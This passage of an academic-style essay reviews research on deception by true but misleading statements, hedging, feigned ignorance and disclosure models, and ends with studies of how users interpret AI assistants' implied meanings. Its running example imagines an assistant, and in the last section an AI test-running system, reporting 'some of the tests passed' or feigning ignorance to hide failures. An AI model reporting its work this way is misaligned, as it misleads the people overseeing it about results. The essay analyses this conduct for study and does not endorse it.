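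The studies tested different children, using different materials and amounts of help, so we can't tell whether a child who catches one kind of unreliable speaker would also catch the others. Children in the deception study also heard beforehand that the speaker was a liar or meant to deceive them, so their success doesn't show when they would begin to suspect someone without being told.

The liars in that study also said false things, and a child can deal with a known liar by believing the opposite of what he says. Suppose instead that all the sweets are in a jar, and a boy who wants his sister to think there are fewer tells her that "some" of them are in it. If she believes the opposite, she will conclude that the jar is empty. To get it right, she has to accept what he said and reject only what he implied, which none of these experiments asked a child to do.

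## How often people suspect a speaker at all

In most of the experiments so far, researchers told participants that the speaker was ignorant, hostile or unreliable, or made this obvious. But the manager has to notice for herself that something may be wrong with "Some of the tests passed." The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks people seldom notice such things on their own, because they hardly ever ask whether a speaker is honest. The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier think people check what they hear all the time, mostly without being aware of it.

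### The passive default

Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory*, holds that listeners normally presume honesty without deciding to, because the possibility of deception doesn't come to mind. Levine considers this consistent with Grice's presumption of cooperation.

He lists five kinds of trigger that can end this state, and allows that there may be others:

- The listener sees that the speaker has a motive to deceive.
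- The speaker behaves in a way that people associate with lying.
- What the speaker says is inconsistent.
- What the speaker says conflicts with something the listener knows.
- Someone else warns the listener.

A trigger strong enough to take the listener over a first threshold makes her suspicious, so she suspends belief and looks for evidence. If the evidence takes her over a second, higher threshold, she concludes that the speaker is deceiving her. If it doesn't, she may stay suspicious for a while, but Levine thinks she eventually goes back to believing what she hears.

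This return to the default could help a speaker who misleads with true statements. If the manager grows suspicious and opens the test log, the passed tests will confirm what her assistant said, so her suspicion may fade and she may believe "not all" again. Levine doesn't discuss this case, but this outcome seems to follow from his theory if people check what a speaker said and not what they inferred from it.

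Targow (2020), in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, used Levine's theory in a California murder appeal to argue that jurors had no reason to doubt a key witness while she was testifying. Because of a ruling by the trial judge, they heard only afterwards that the defence had evidence against her account. This is an advocate's argument, and the theory only partly supports it, since under the theory triggers can raise suspicion long after the event.

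### Lie detection and base rates

People are poor at telling lies from truths even when they try. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages lasting just under a minute. Across the studies, judges averaged 54 per cent correct, where guessing would give 50, and the best of 292 groups reached only 73 per cent. The review excluded studies in which the judges already knew the speakers, so its average is little evidence of how well a manager and an assistant who have worked together for years could detect each other's lies.

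The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review correctly classified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies. This reflects the truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. On a simple average across studies, people judged 57 per cent of messages to be true, although in most studies only half were.

Levine argues that the bias usually serves people well, because most messages outside the laboratory are honest. He and Hee Sun Park proposed a formula in 2001 that shows why this matters:

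accuracy = (share of honest messages × accuracy for truths) + (share of lies × accuracy for lies)

Suppose that 90 of every 100 messages are honest. Someone who judges as well as the average laboratory participant will correctly believe about 55 of the honest ones and catch about 5 of the 10 lies, so she will be right about 60 times, while someone who believes everything will be right 90 times. On these figures, believing everything is more accurate when more than about 55 per cent of messages are honest. Serota, Park and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In all three, accuracy rose with that share, as this calculation predicts.

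But the formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. In the example, the person who judges each message catches about 5 lies and wrongly doubts about 35 honest messages, so her scrutiny is worthwhile only if believing a lie does more than seven times as much harm as doubting a truth. The manager may well be in that position. If reading the log takes an hour and a needless delay wastes forty, reading it after every report would take 100 hours and save 400.

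The right base rate also depends on who is speaking. Levine cites a nationally representative survey of 1,000 people in which the most common number of lies reported for the past day was zero, while a few people reported a great many. The survey relies on people admitting to their lies, but if it is roughly accurate, the manager can learn little from the average rate of honesty about an assistant she has already caught giving a misleading answer.

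### Counting unprompted thoughts

Everyone in a lie-detection experiment knows that some of the speakers may be lying. Levine thinks people would believe far more of what they hear if the researchers didn't prompt them to think about lying.

Researchers can test how often people suspect a speaker by asking them what they were thinking and counting how often honesty comes up. *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (Clare, 2014) describes two such experiments, each using interviews with sixteen answers. Some participants listed their thoughts before being asked to judge the speaker's honesty, and others listed them afterwards.

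| How participants heard the answers | Answers that prompted a thought about honesty, thoughts listed first | Answers that prompted a thought about honesty, honesty question first |
|---|---|---|
| On video (72 people) | 4.2% | 23.9% |
| Face to face (68 people) | under 1% | 8.5% |

Levine's paper reports this as fewer than 5 per cent of participants, but Clare's figures are percentages of answers. In a sixteen-answer interview, 4.2 per cent is an average of about 0.67 answers per viewer, so as many as two thirds of the viewers could have thought about honesty once. The face-to-face result supports Levine better, because at that rate no more than about one participant in six can have mentioned honesty at all.

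Clare then tested whether people become more alert when they have something at stake. He showed 186 students a ten-minute job interview. Some thought the applicant wanted a minor research job, while others thought she might join a board whose advice could affect them. These stakes had no reliable effect on how often the students thought about her honesty. Explicit instructions to look for lies increased the average number of such thoughts, but only from 0.57 to 1.17 per person, out of about seven relevant thoughts in total. Across all conditions, 59 per cent of participants mentioned honesty at least once, about as many as commented on the cut of the applicant's blouse.

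Students who received no instructions and listed their thoughts first averaged only 0.42 thoughts about honesty, even though a job applicant's obvious reason to exaggerate should have triggered suspicion. Clare raises the possibility that this motive may instead have made everyone somewhat suspicious, hiding any effect of the stakes. He adds that the low counts are evidence against this, provided that listing thoughts is a valid measure.

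Very implausible content does make people doubt. Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore showed people one of six online videos, including lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an exaggerated satire of one. Viewers then listed their thoughts, and a computer searched the lists for words related to deception. Only the satire produced much disbelief, and some viewers accepted even that. The search would have missed doubts that people expressed in other words or didn't write down.

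### How people find out

If people seldom suspect a lie when they hear it, they should discover most lies later and by other means. In 2002, Park, Levine and three colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how. According to Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, the students had mostly relied on other people's information, physical evidence, their own knowledge or a confession, and seldom on how the liar behaved. They discovered most of the lies hours, weeks or months later. Across the four studies of this kind available by 2019, 82 per cent of the clues people reported were unrelated to behaviour, though a later study did not find this effect.

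People may be more likely to remember lies that took a long time to come out, so for ten weeks Sánchez and colleagues had 25 students fill in a survey each time they thought they had detected a lie. The students reported 67 lies. In 41 cases (61 per cent), they discovered the lie without having suspected anything, as someone might when a photograph from a party shows that a friend hadn't spent the weekend studying. The other 26 discoveries began with a suspicion. The students detected 43 per cent of the lies within ten minutes, so quick discovery was more common than the 2002 study suggests.

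Twenty-six suspicions are about one per student in ten weeks. The true number must be higher, since the survey didn't ask about suspicions that were never confirmed. It also couldn't include lies the students never discovered, and nobody checked whether the 67 were really lies.

Knowing a speaker's circumstances can make it much easier to judge whether they are lying. Sánchez and colleagues describe an experiment by Bond and others in which people who could only watch the speakers were right 51 per cent of the time. Those who also knew what each speaker stood to gain by lying were right 76 per cent of the time, and those who knew only the incentives were right 97 per cent of the time. Watching the speakers evidently distracted people from better information. Incentives are a less reliable guide when some people with a reason to lie tell the truth, but the manager would probably learn more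 by finding out that her assistant wants another week than by studying his face.

She could also question him. Levine reports an experiment in which experts who could freely question possible cheats judged more than 90 per cent of them correctly, but he warns that badly chosen questions can make people do worse than guessing.

### Deception by leaving things out

Most of this evidence concerns lies, but Levine's definition of deception also includes omissions, evasions and true information that leads to a false conclusion. He leaves the differences between these forms to information manipulation theory, which his colleague Steven McCornack published in 1992.

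McCornack proposed that deceivers covertly violate Grice's maxims while their listeners continue to assume that the maxims are being followed. Lying violates the maxim of quality, leaving something out violates quantity, changing the subject violates relevance, and speaking vaguely violates manner.

McCornack and four colleagues revised the theory in 2014 to explain how people produce such messages. Levine takes from it the idea that people can deceive without planning to, because a speaker may realise only after speaking that his words were deceptive. The assistant might say "some" on impulse and realise on his way out what the manager will conclude. If he never intends to mislead the manager and never notices that he has, Levine counts his answer as honest.

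In the studies of false implicatures and of teachers who leave things out, adults and six-year-olds often disapproved of true but misleading answers. These participants knew what the speaker had left out, so their disapproval shows how listeners treat an omission they have discovered, but not how often they discover one.

Levine treats different forms of deception as interchangeable for his purposes. This seems reasonable for the motives behind them, but less so for detection. He thinks people detect deception most accurately by comparing what the speaker said with the facts or by obtaining a confession. "Some of the tests passed" matches the facts even if others failed, and an assistant that has said nothing false has less to confess. The figures for detected lies may therefore overstate how well people catch misleading truths.

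### The case for constant checking

Sperber, Mercier and their co-authors set out the opposing view in their 2010 paper on epistemic vigilance, discussed earlier. Part of their case is evolutionary. If speakers could easily mislead listeners, listeners would do better to stop listening, and speakers would gain nothing by talking. Because communication has survived, listeners must have some protection. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argued that people are much harder to fool than most people think, because they compare what they hear with what they already believe, and need good arguments or a trusted source before they accept something implausible.

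Levine argues instead that communication survives because societies deter deception by teaching children not to lie and punishing adults who do, so listeners have little need to detect it themselves. This deterrence would work less well against misleading truths if people are less sure that these count as lying, as the earlier studies suggest.

Some recent findings support Mercier. Setionago (2026), in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, reports four large experiments in which people found true messages more persuasive than false ones and were more likely to share them. If listeners accepted everything equally, true messages would have no such advantage. However, true but misleading statements might have the same advantage.

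There is also evidence that people consider what a speaker says when they judge honesty. In the last of four experiments, *The Source of the Truth Bias* found support for the idea that people believe a speaker more when the statement seems more internally consistent. But the participants were judging whether speakers were lying, so the result doesn't show that people check for consistency unprompted.

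Generally distrustful people don't seem to check more, either. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* (2025) found no evidence that how trusting people are affects whether they judge information to be true. Research described in PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* suggests that people underestimate others' honesty. This fits Levine's theory if people hold a low opinion of others in general but don't think of it while listening. It is harder to reconcile with a third theory, Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account, which says that people without better information believe a speaker because they think most people are honest. But people can overestimate how often others lie and still think that others usually tell the truth.

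### What would settle it

Levine and Mercier can both explain why viewers doubted the satire. On Levine's theory, its absurdity triggered their suspicion. Mercier can reply that viewers noticed the absurdity only because they were already checking. Counting viewers' thoughts can't decide between these explanations, since the checks Sperber and Mercier describe needn't be conscious. Levine's theory is also hard to separate from Street's, because, as Levine and Street acknowledge in *Lie–truth judgments*, their theories propose very different processes but predict much of the same behaviour.

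The two views differ most clearly on slight reasons for doubt that fall below Levine's first threshold, the point at which a listener starts to wonder about the speaker. If Levine is right, such a reason should have no effect, whereas if people check constantly, it should slightly reduce their trust, even when they aren't aware of any suspicion.

Researchers could test this with "some" by adapting the story about the colleague and the exam. They could mention in passing what she would gain if the participant failed, and vary the amount from trivial to large. Participants would decide how many questions to answer and then list their thoughts, without being asked whether she was misleading anyone. Each person would have to read several such stories, because if people switched abruptly but at different thresholds, the group's average trust would still decline gradually. The results would support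 Mercier's view if people answered more of the questions as the colleague's gain increased, without listing any thought about her honesty. They would favour Levine's view if people relied on "not all" until they began to wonder about her.

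## Hedging and pretended ignorance

The assistant who wants an extra week needs his manager to believe that he knows the results, or she won't take "some of the tests passed" to mean that not all did. Suppose instead that he wants to ship today and has read in the log that three of the forty tests failed. If he says "some", she will conclude that not all of them passed, which he now wants to hide, and if he changes the subject, she will wonder why. But he could say, "The ones I saw first thing this morning passed. I've had meetings since." Both sentences can be true even if he read the rest of the log between meetings. The manager will conclude that he doesn't know about the other tests, and she has no reason to think that any failed.

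The assistant avoids implying "not all" by pretending not to know, and the manager can't hold the assistant's silence against him because he seems to have nothing to tell. A plain evasion protects him less. Franke and colleagues quote Theresa May, who was asked in 2016, when she was British prime minister, whether the country should have access to the European single market after Brexit. She answered that she wanted "the best possible deal" on trade. A prime minister almost certainly has a view on that question, so her listeners could ask what she was avoiding.

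### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have calculated how much a seller reveals by keeping quiet. In the simplest model, the quality of her product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. She knows the quality and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing, but she can't lie.

Suppose buyers at first treat a silent seller as average and pay 0.5. Every seller whose product is better than 0.5 will then prove it, which leaves only the worse half silent. Their average is 0.25, so buyers lower their price to 0.25, and every silent seller with a better product than that now discloses too. The price buyers pay silent sellers keeps halving until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

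A seller can also be vague, for example by proving only that her quality is above 0.1. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) observe in *Spin Doctors*, an experimental study of vague disclosure, that bad news often takes this form. If buyers know that she knows the exact figure, they should pay her about 0.1, since a seller with anything much better would have proved more. If they think she knows only that it is above 0.1, they should pay 0.55, the average of everything between 0.1 and 1.

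### When the seller may not know

Ronald Dye (1985) and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) studied what happens when buyers aren't sure that the seller is informed. Let q be the probability that she knows her product's quality. If she doesn't know it, she has to stay silent, and she can't prove that she doesn't know.

An informed seller compares her quality with the price that buyers pay for silence, which we can call t. She discloses if her quality is above t and keeps quiet if it is below. The silent sellers are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − q of all sellers know nothing, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share q × t know that their quality is below t, and their average is t/2. Buyers pay the average of the whole mixture:

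t = [(1 − q)/2 + q t²/2] / [(1 − q) + q t]

Solving this for t gives

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

If half of the sellers are informed, t is 0.41, and if nine in ten are, it is 0.24. Unravelling stops at t, which reaches zero only if every seller is informed (q = 1).

| Chance that a seller is informed (q) | Price of silence (t) | Share of all sellers who stay silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding something |
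|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

In the last row, only one seller in a hundred is really ignorant, but about one informed seller in eleven can still pass as ignorant.

The buyers in this model know that many silent sellers are concealing something, pay accordingly, and break even on average. Sellers who honestly don't know their product's value bear the loss. When q is 0.9, every silent seller receives 0.24, although the ignorant sellers' products are worth 0.5 on average and the concealers' products 0.12. An honest seller would therefore gain a lot by proving her ignorance. If every ignorant seller could do that, buyers would know that anyone still silent was informed, and unravelling would be complete.

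Silence should also make a buyer think it more likely that the seller is ignorant, because an ignorant seller is always silent and an informed one only sometimes is. If q is 0.9, the seller's silence lowers the probability that she is informed from 90 per cent to 68 per cent. Likewise, when the assistant talks as if he hasn't read the log, his manager should become somewhat more confident that he hasn't, even if she knows that he sometimes pretends.

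The seller could also avoid pretending ignorance by not opening the log. "I haven't looked" would then be true, and no later inquiry could show that he knew. The model takes q as given, so it leaves out sellers who choose not to find out.

### People who trust silence too much

Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender had private information and a receiver had to act on what the sender did or didn't disclose. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

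Jin and colleagues also asked receivers what they believed, and the receivers' answers were closely related to their actions. This makes it less likely that receivers saw through the silence and then acted carelessly. They seem to have misjudged which senders keep quiet.

A few trusting buyers are enough to make silence profitable for some sellers. Suppose, in the earlier case where every seller is informed, that a share n of buyers always assume a silent seller's quality is average and pay 0.5, while the rest correctly work out who stays silent. A seller who can't tell the two kinds of buyer apart will stay silent whenever her quality is below n/(1 + n). If one buyer in five is trusting, the worst sixth of sellers stay silent.

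With just under a third of buyers trusting, the threshold is 0.24, the same as when all buyers are careful but one seller in ten is ignorant. An observer who saw only which informed sellers disclosed couldn't tell these situations apart, yet they call for different remedies. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about their research, recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". That would help trusting buyers, but it would do little for careful ones, who already understand silence and still can't tell which sellers are ignorant.

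Feedback has a similar limit. Receivers who repeatedly learn what a silent sender was hiding can correct how they interpret silence. But if the manager later discovers that three tests failed, she still hasn't learned whether her assistant knew.

### What a hedge commits the speaker to

The assistant can also avoid admitting that he knows about the failed tests by saying that all the tests "may" have passed, or that they passed "as far as I know". These are hedges, expressions that weaken a speaker's commitment to a claim.

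Lorson, Cummins and Rohde (2021), in *Strategic Use of (Un)certainty Expressions*, apply the thresholds from Schuster and Degen's work on "probably" to verbs. They assume that "know" has a higher threshold of certainty than "believe", so if the assistant says "I believe all the tests passed", the manager can infer that he isn't sure enough to say "I know".

Listeners interpret a hedge by the same reasoning that takes them from "some" to "not all", applied to the speaker's confidence instead of the tests. The competence assumption is much easier to accept here, because people usually know roughly how sure they are. A listener who doubts the inference will therefore mostly be doubting the speaker's motives.

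It is less clear what she should compare a hedge with. The assistant could have said "I know all the tests passed", "it's certain that all the tests passed" or just "all the tests passed". Teigen and Juanchich (2024) note that "certain" is at the top of scales of verbal probability, close to 100 per cent, but that researchers have rarely compared statements using it with plain ones.

Hedges differ in how much evidence they suggest the speaker has and in what it takes to prove him wrong or dishonest. "All the tests may have passed" suggests that he has little evidence, and hardly any result could prove him wrong. "As far as I know, all the tests passed" suggests that he is better informed, but its value depends on how much he has checked. If three tests turn out to have failed, the manager can't accuse him of lying unless she can show that he knew.

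"Some studies suggest that this supplement improves sleep" attributes the claim to other people, and it is true even if two studies found an effect and twenty found none. A careful listener who thinks the speaker has read the studies may infer from "some" that others found no effect. A less careful listener may hear only scientific caution and consider the speaker more reliable because of it.

Courtroom witnesses have good reason to choose such words. Zheng and colleagues discuss a flight attendant who was cross-examined about whether she had falsified an incident report. She answered that, to her knowledge, a colleague had once "corrected" one. Someone who assumed she was cooperating would take this as a truthful denial. Zheng and colleagues argue that a listener alert to her interests should not readily trust the denial, which she only implied. In their analysis, the answer helps her, but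 she could lose that advantage if an inconsistency came to light. The hedge gives her some protection, because if another report surfaced, she could say that she hadn't known of it.

A speaker may also hedge because a mistake would have serious consequences. Lorson and colleagues give the example of Republican senators who, just after the votes were counted in 2020, refused to say that Donald Trump had lost. Some may have been sure he had lost and feared reprisals for saying so. Others may have thought he still had a very slim chance and not wanted to risk being wrong. This second group was hedging honestly, but they would have needed less certainty to make a plain statement on a subject where a mistake mattered less. So even an honest hedge reflects both how sure the speaker is and how serious an error would be for her.

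### How people choose their words

Several experiments have looked at whether people use vague or uncertain language strategically. In work by Mol, Verbrugge and Hendriks, which Franke and colleagues describe, people played a version of Mastermind in which each player tried to guess the other's secret sequence of four colours. After each guess, the other player chose descriptions from a list to report how many colours matched. Clear reports helped the opponent win. Some players tended to choose quantifiers that revealed less than they knew, but others didn't. The guesser knew that the reporter could see the whole sequence, so the reporter could not feign ignorance by being vague.

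In their own card game, Franke and colleagues prevented pretence in another way, by telling participants that the guesser knew the two of them were competing, so that no one could choose messages to hide the conflict. This made the results easier to interpret but removed the conditions under which pretended ignorance is most useful.

Lorson and colleagues studied uncertainty words directly. In their main experiment, 83 people played a detective investigating an art theft. Each briefed a colleague about one suspect and interrogated a second suspect. They looked at pieces of evidence, such as a bank statement or a friend's remark about money troubles, and then completed sentences like "I ___ that you were in need of money" with "know" or "believe". Afterwards they rated how certain each piece of evidence made them, from 0 to 100.

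Participants mostly matched their words to the evidence, rating it at 83 on average when they had chosen "know" and 65 when they had chosen "believe". But their choice also depended on the situation. For evidence of average strength, the chance of "know" in the researchers' statistical model was about 31 per cent in the briefing and 45 per cent in the interrogation.

If this shift was strategic, it was the opposite of pretended ignorance. The detectives claimed more certainty than they had, presumably to make the suspect think denial was pointless. "Know" may be especially useful for this because it presents what follows as already settled. Lorson and others found in 2019 that people were less likely to challenge information presented this way than information a speaker asserted outright.

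Politeness could also explain the result. Perhaps the detectives were frank with the suspect and toned down their certainty when contradicting a colleague. Lorson and colleagues lean towards the strategic explanation but admit they can't rule out politeness. The two scenes differed in power as well as cooperation, and there was no neutral scene to show how the same people would talk when they had no reason to bluff or be tactful.

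Many participants also said "know" about some evidence and "believe" about other evidence that they rated more highly. Either their standards changed during the task or they didn't always choose the strongest word they were entitled to. In either case, a listener can judge only roughly from a single "believe" how sure the speaker is, even when the speaker isn't trying to deceive her.

The evidence is clearer that people understate their certainty out of kindness. Lorson and colleagues report a 2015 study by Juanchich and Sirota in which people had to tell a friend about a misfortune that was 50 per cent likely. Tactful speakers used phrases such as "a small probability". In a 2016 study by Holtgraves and Perdew, people hedged more about a car needing a new transmission than about a less serious problem that was just as likely.

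It is uncertain whether listeners correct for this. Bonnefon and Villejoubert found in 2006 that people judged severe outcomes more likely than the speaker had conveyed, as we would expect if they suspected tact. But listeners in Holtgraves and Perdew's study gave the transmission problem a lower probability than the less serious one. Lorson and colleagues conclude from these studies that listeners make allowances for tactful speakers, although the second result seems to be evidence against this.

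### Telling an honest hedge from a strategic one

An honest hedge lowers the listener's confidence to the speaker's own level, whereas a strategic hedge makes the speaker seem less sure than she is, so that the listener draws the wrong conclusion or can't blame her later. A speaker who hedges strategically would drop the hedge if the facts suited her. For example, an assistant that hasn't read the test log will say "as far as I know" whether the tests passed or failed, but one that has read it and wants the code released will add the phrase only if they failed.

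The manager hears only one of these answers, and the words are the same. His behaviour may not reveal the pretence either, because people are good at acting ignorant. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) showed adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they had never seen it. Across two experiments with 1,001 people, the pretenders needed about as many guesses as genuine players. How long they took over a move also depended on how uncertain a genuine player would have been, and other people couldn't tell who was pretending.

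These players had to pretend ignorance over a whole series of moves, whereas the assistant has to do it for only a sentence or two. But nobody could question the players, and they didn't have to remember what they had told anyone the day before.

Hedging also has drawbacks for honest speakers. According to research that Lorson and colleagues cite, people who hedge seem less authoritative and less confident, though warmer. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) report in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* that science messages spread less well online when they express uncertainty. Unlike the ignorant seller, who has to stay silent, an ignorant speaker can avoid these drawbacks by sounding surer than she is. If enough honest people do that, a larger share of the remaining hedges will come from people with something to hide, and listeners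 will have more reason to distrust the honest speakers who still hedge.

A long record would help the manager more than a single answer. In the seller model with q at 0.9, suppose one seller discloses everything she knows and another hides any quality below 0.24. The first is silent about 10 per cent of her products, whose average quality is 0.5, while the second is silent about 32 per cent, whose average quality is 0.24. A buyer who eventually learned the quality of everything they sold could tell the two sellers apart. Similarly, the manager could check whether her assistant's busy mornings tend to coincide with days when tests fail.

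She can also ask him a question that the hedge leaves open. Zheng and colleagues' transcripts include the cross-examination of Richard Ofshe, an expert on police coercion who testified for the defence in the West Memphis Three trials of 1994. The prosecutor asked how many states and how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. Ofshe replied that no state ever had. The prosecutor noticed that this answered only half the question and asked again, "How many courts?" Ofshe then described a case that had ended in the rejection of a line of testimony that would have been based on his own.

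The manager can likewise ask, "How many of the forty results have you seen?" If the assistant answers "all of them", he can no longer claim ignorance, and she can ask how many failed. If he gives a lower number, he is lying, and a record of who opened the log and when might expose the lie.

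## What users assume an AI assistant knows and wants

Suppose the manager asks an AI system that runs the company's tests, and it replies, "Some of the tests passed." To conclude that not all of them did, she has to assume that the system has all forty results and that it would have told her if every test had passed. She may find the first assumption easy, since software doesn't get called away before it has read all the results. The second is less obvious. According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), a theory of how people adapt to different conversation partners, a listener who draws a pragmatic inference assumes that the partner had a reason to choose this wording over an available alternative. If the manager thinks the system had no reason to prefer "some" to "all", she can conclude only what the words guarantee, which is that at least some of the tests passed.

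### Talking to machines

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and others proposed that people treat computers as social actors, for example by being polite to them and attributing personalities to them. If so, people might also presume that a computer is cooperating.

Later research found that people talk to machines differently than to each other. Wu and Cai report that people use simpler language with machines and are less polite to them. People also reuse a computer's words more than a person's, especially if the computer seems basic, perhaps to make sure they are understood.

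More recently, people seem to expect the machine to adapt to them. In 2023, Loy and Demberg studied descriptions such as "the book on the right", which can mean the speaker's right or the listener's. Participants described things from their own point of view more often to a computer than to a person, and more often to a modern computer than to an old one. In another 2023 study, Peña and others found that people considered a human partner's point of view more than a computer's. The difference disappeared when the researchers stressed that the computer was a collaborator with the same goal.

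### Messages from ChatGPT

Most of this research concerns what people say to machines, but Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, tested how people interpret what a machine tells them. They reused the coloured-shapes game from their work on adult and child speakers, but told 40 participants that the messages came from ChatGPT. In the game, "red" suggests a red square, because a sender who meant another red shape could have named that shape.

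Participants in the ChatGPT study gave the favoured shape an average of 60 points out of 100. In the earlier study, it received 71 points when the supposed sender was an adult and 57 when the sender was a four-year-old. When asked to explain an answer, 11 of the 40 ChatGPT-study participants mentioned the message the sender could have used but didn't, compared with 17 of 40 for the adult sender.

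Yet the same participants thought highly of ChatGPT's ability. The researchers showed them the task from the sender's side and asked how ChatGPT would choose a message. Of the 40 participants, 25 described it eliminating the ambiguous one, and one wrote, "ChatGPT is a master at this". When the researchers then explained the reasoning the task required and asked how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of it, the average answer was 4.05 on a five-point scale. Most of those who gave it a 5 had given the favoured shape few points in the game.

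The difference between ChatGPT and the child did not hold up in a later comparison. In her dissertation, Mayn compared the same ChatGPT results with the second, larger experiment on adult and child senders, where the child's messages had earned 62 points. ChatGPT and the child no longer differed reliably, but ChatGPT still scored lower than the adult. Even the difference from the adult comes from comparing groups recruited for separate studies. The researchers collected the ChatGPT data in November 2023, when the version they described to participants could accept only text, and most participants had little experience with it. People who now use such systems every day may interpret them differently.

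### Able, but perhaps not trying

Some participants may have rated ChatGPT's ability highly because they had just learned how to solve the puzzle. Half of the 40 explained their answer as a guess between two shapes, so they may not have thought of the unused message until they saw the sender's side. Their low scores would reflect their own difficulty with the game. But some people given an adult sender had the same difficulty, so that difficulty can't by itself explain why ChatGPT scored lower.

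Mayn and colleagues also suggest that people may believe ChatGPT can choose the most helpful message without believing that it will. These people would doubt line 2 of the five-line derivation, that the speaker would have used the stronger statement if it were true. Alternatively, people may try less hard to work out what a machine means, because they find it easier to imagine themselves in another person's place than in a machine's.

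Doubt about ChatGPT does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the score of 60 is below the 67 points that the researchers' model predicts even for a sender who picks true messages at random. The score for the four-year-old sender was also below 67.

Mayn tested whether people's answers fit this prediction when the sender is a machine with no intentions. Participants played with a simple program called basic_message_picker, which the instructions said chose any true message at random. Of the 79 people in the analysis, only one gave answers close to 67 in the first round. At least 65 per cent divided their points equally between the two shapes. Some participants had to list every message the program could have used for each shape. They did so accurately, but it didn't improve their answers.

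A few participants assumed the program chose sensibly, despite the instructions. But most seem to have stopped considering the alternatives once they knew that nobody was choosing between them. A manager who sees her AI system this way would read "some" literally and miss even the slight evidence against "all" that a random choice among true statements provides.

However, people may not interpret "some" the way they interpret "red" in the shape game. Working out the game takes effort, whereas nearly all of Geurts and Pouscoulous's students inferred "not all" from a stranger's remark about Verdi operas. If "not all" comes from grammar or habit, people could infer it from an AI system's answer without deciding whether the system is cooperative. We can't tell whether they do from the ChatGPT study or the experiment with the random program, because both used only the shape game.

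### A machine introduced as a partner

Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, found that people were much more willing to fill in what a machine leaves out. Their 114 participants watched the readings of four simulated drones and had to click on any value that became critical. Participants learned about some of the coming problems from a briefing, and a voice assistant announced problems as they arose. The assistant described each problem in full to one group ("drone 3, battery low"). With the other group, it left out details that the participant should have known from the briefing, and might say only "battery low".

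Participants' first click after a shortened alert was on a value the assistant intended in 92.7 per cent of cases. Someone relying only on the words would have clicked on one first in 29 per cent of cases. By the end of a scene, participants had found an intended value after 95.3 per cent of shortened alerts, only 2.6 percentage points lower than after full ones.

The participants did this without thinking the assistant unusually competent or trustworthy, since the two groups gave similar ratings for both. Das and colleagues point to how they introduced the assistant. They told participants that it would help them, and "Mission Control" gave both the same briefing. People in the ChatGPT study learned only that ChatGPT had written the messages. This fits Peña's finding that people treat a computer more like a human partner when told that it shares their goal.

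But the two tasks call for different inferences. A participant who expects drone 3's battery to fail can interpret "battery low" by recalling the briefing, without wondering why the assistant didn't name the drone. The drone task shows that people combine a machine's words with what they already know. To get from "some" to "not all", the manager must also consider what the system could have said instead.

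The assistant that described every problem in full often ran out of speaking time and could then only beep. A beep didn't identify the critical value, so participants had to find it themselves among the 24 changing numbers. This assistant named none of the 332 problems that arose late in a scene, and participants caught 47 per cent of them. With the other assistant, which announced 83 per cent of the late problems, they caught nearly 90 per cent.

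### What users think the system knows

In the shape game, people could take for granted that ChatGPT knew which shape it was supposed to indicate. Outside such games, users have to judge what a system knows, and they tend to overestimate it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in the answers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with the models' internal confidence. When the answers came with the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better.

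These participants were judging whether an answer was correct, whereas the manager has to judge whether the system received all the results. A system that can explain every kind of software test may still have received only half of today's log. But a long, fluent reply might well also make her more confident that the system has all the results.

The apple model can quantify the effect of this mistake. Suppose a helpful AI system has seen two of three apples and reports that some are red. A user who knows how many it has seen should give "all three are red" a probability of 0.38. A user who is sure that it has seen all three will give a probability of 0.11, and one who is 90 per cent sure will give 0.14. The system has neither lied nor withheld anything, but the last two users think "all" is much less likely than the evidence supports. Users are therefore more likely to infer "not all" from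 an assistant that seems to know everything, whether or not the inference is true.

People don't expect language models to have sound knowledge of everything. Wu and Cai describe an experiment by Rao and others, who recorded brain activity while people read sentences containing errors. An implausible word produced a smaller N400, a brain response to unexpected words, when readers believed that a language model had written the sentence. *A model of rational interlocutors* takes this to mean that readers expected implausible content from a language model. Readers who expect an occasional absurd sentence may still assume that the system has all the facts relevant to their question.

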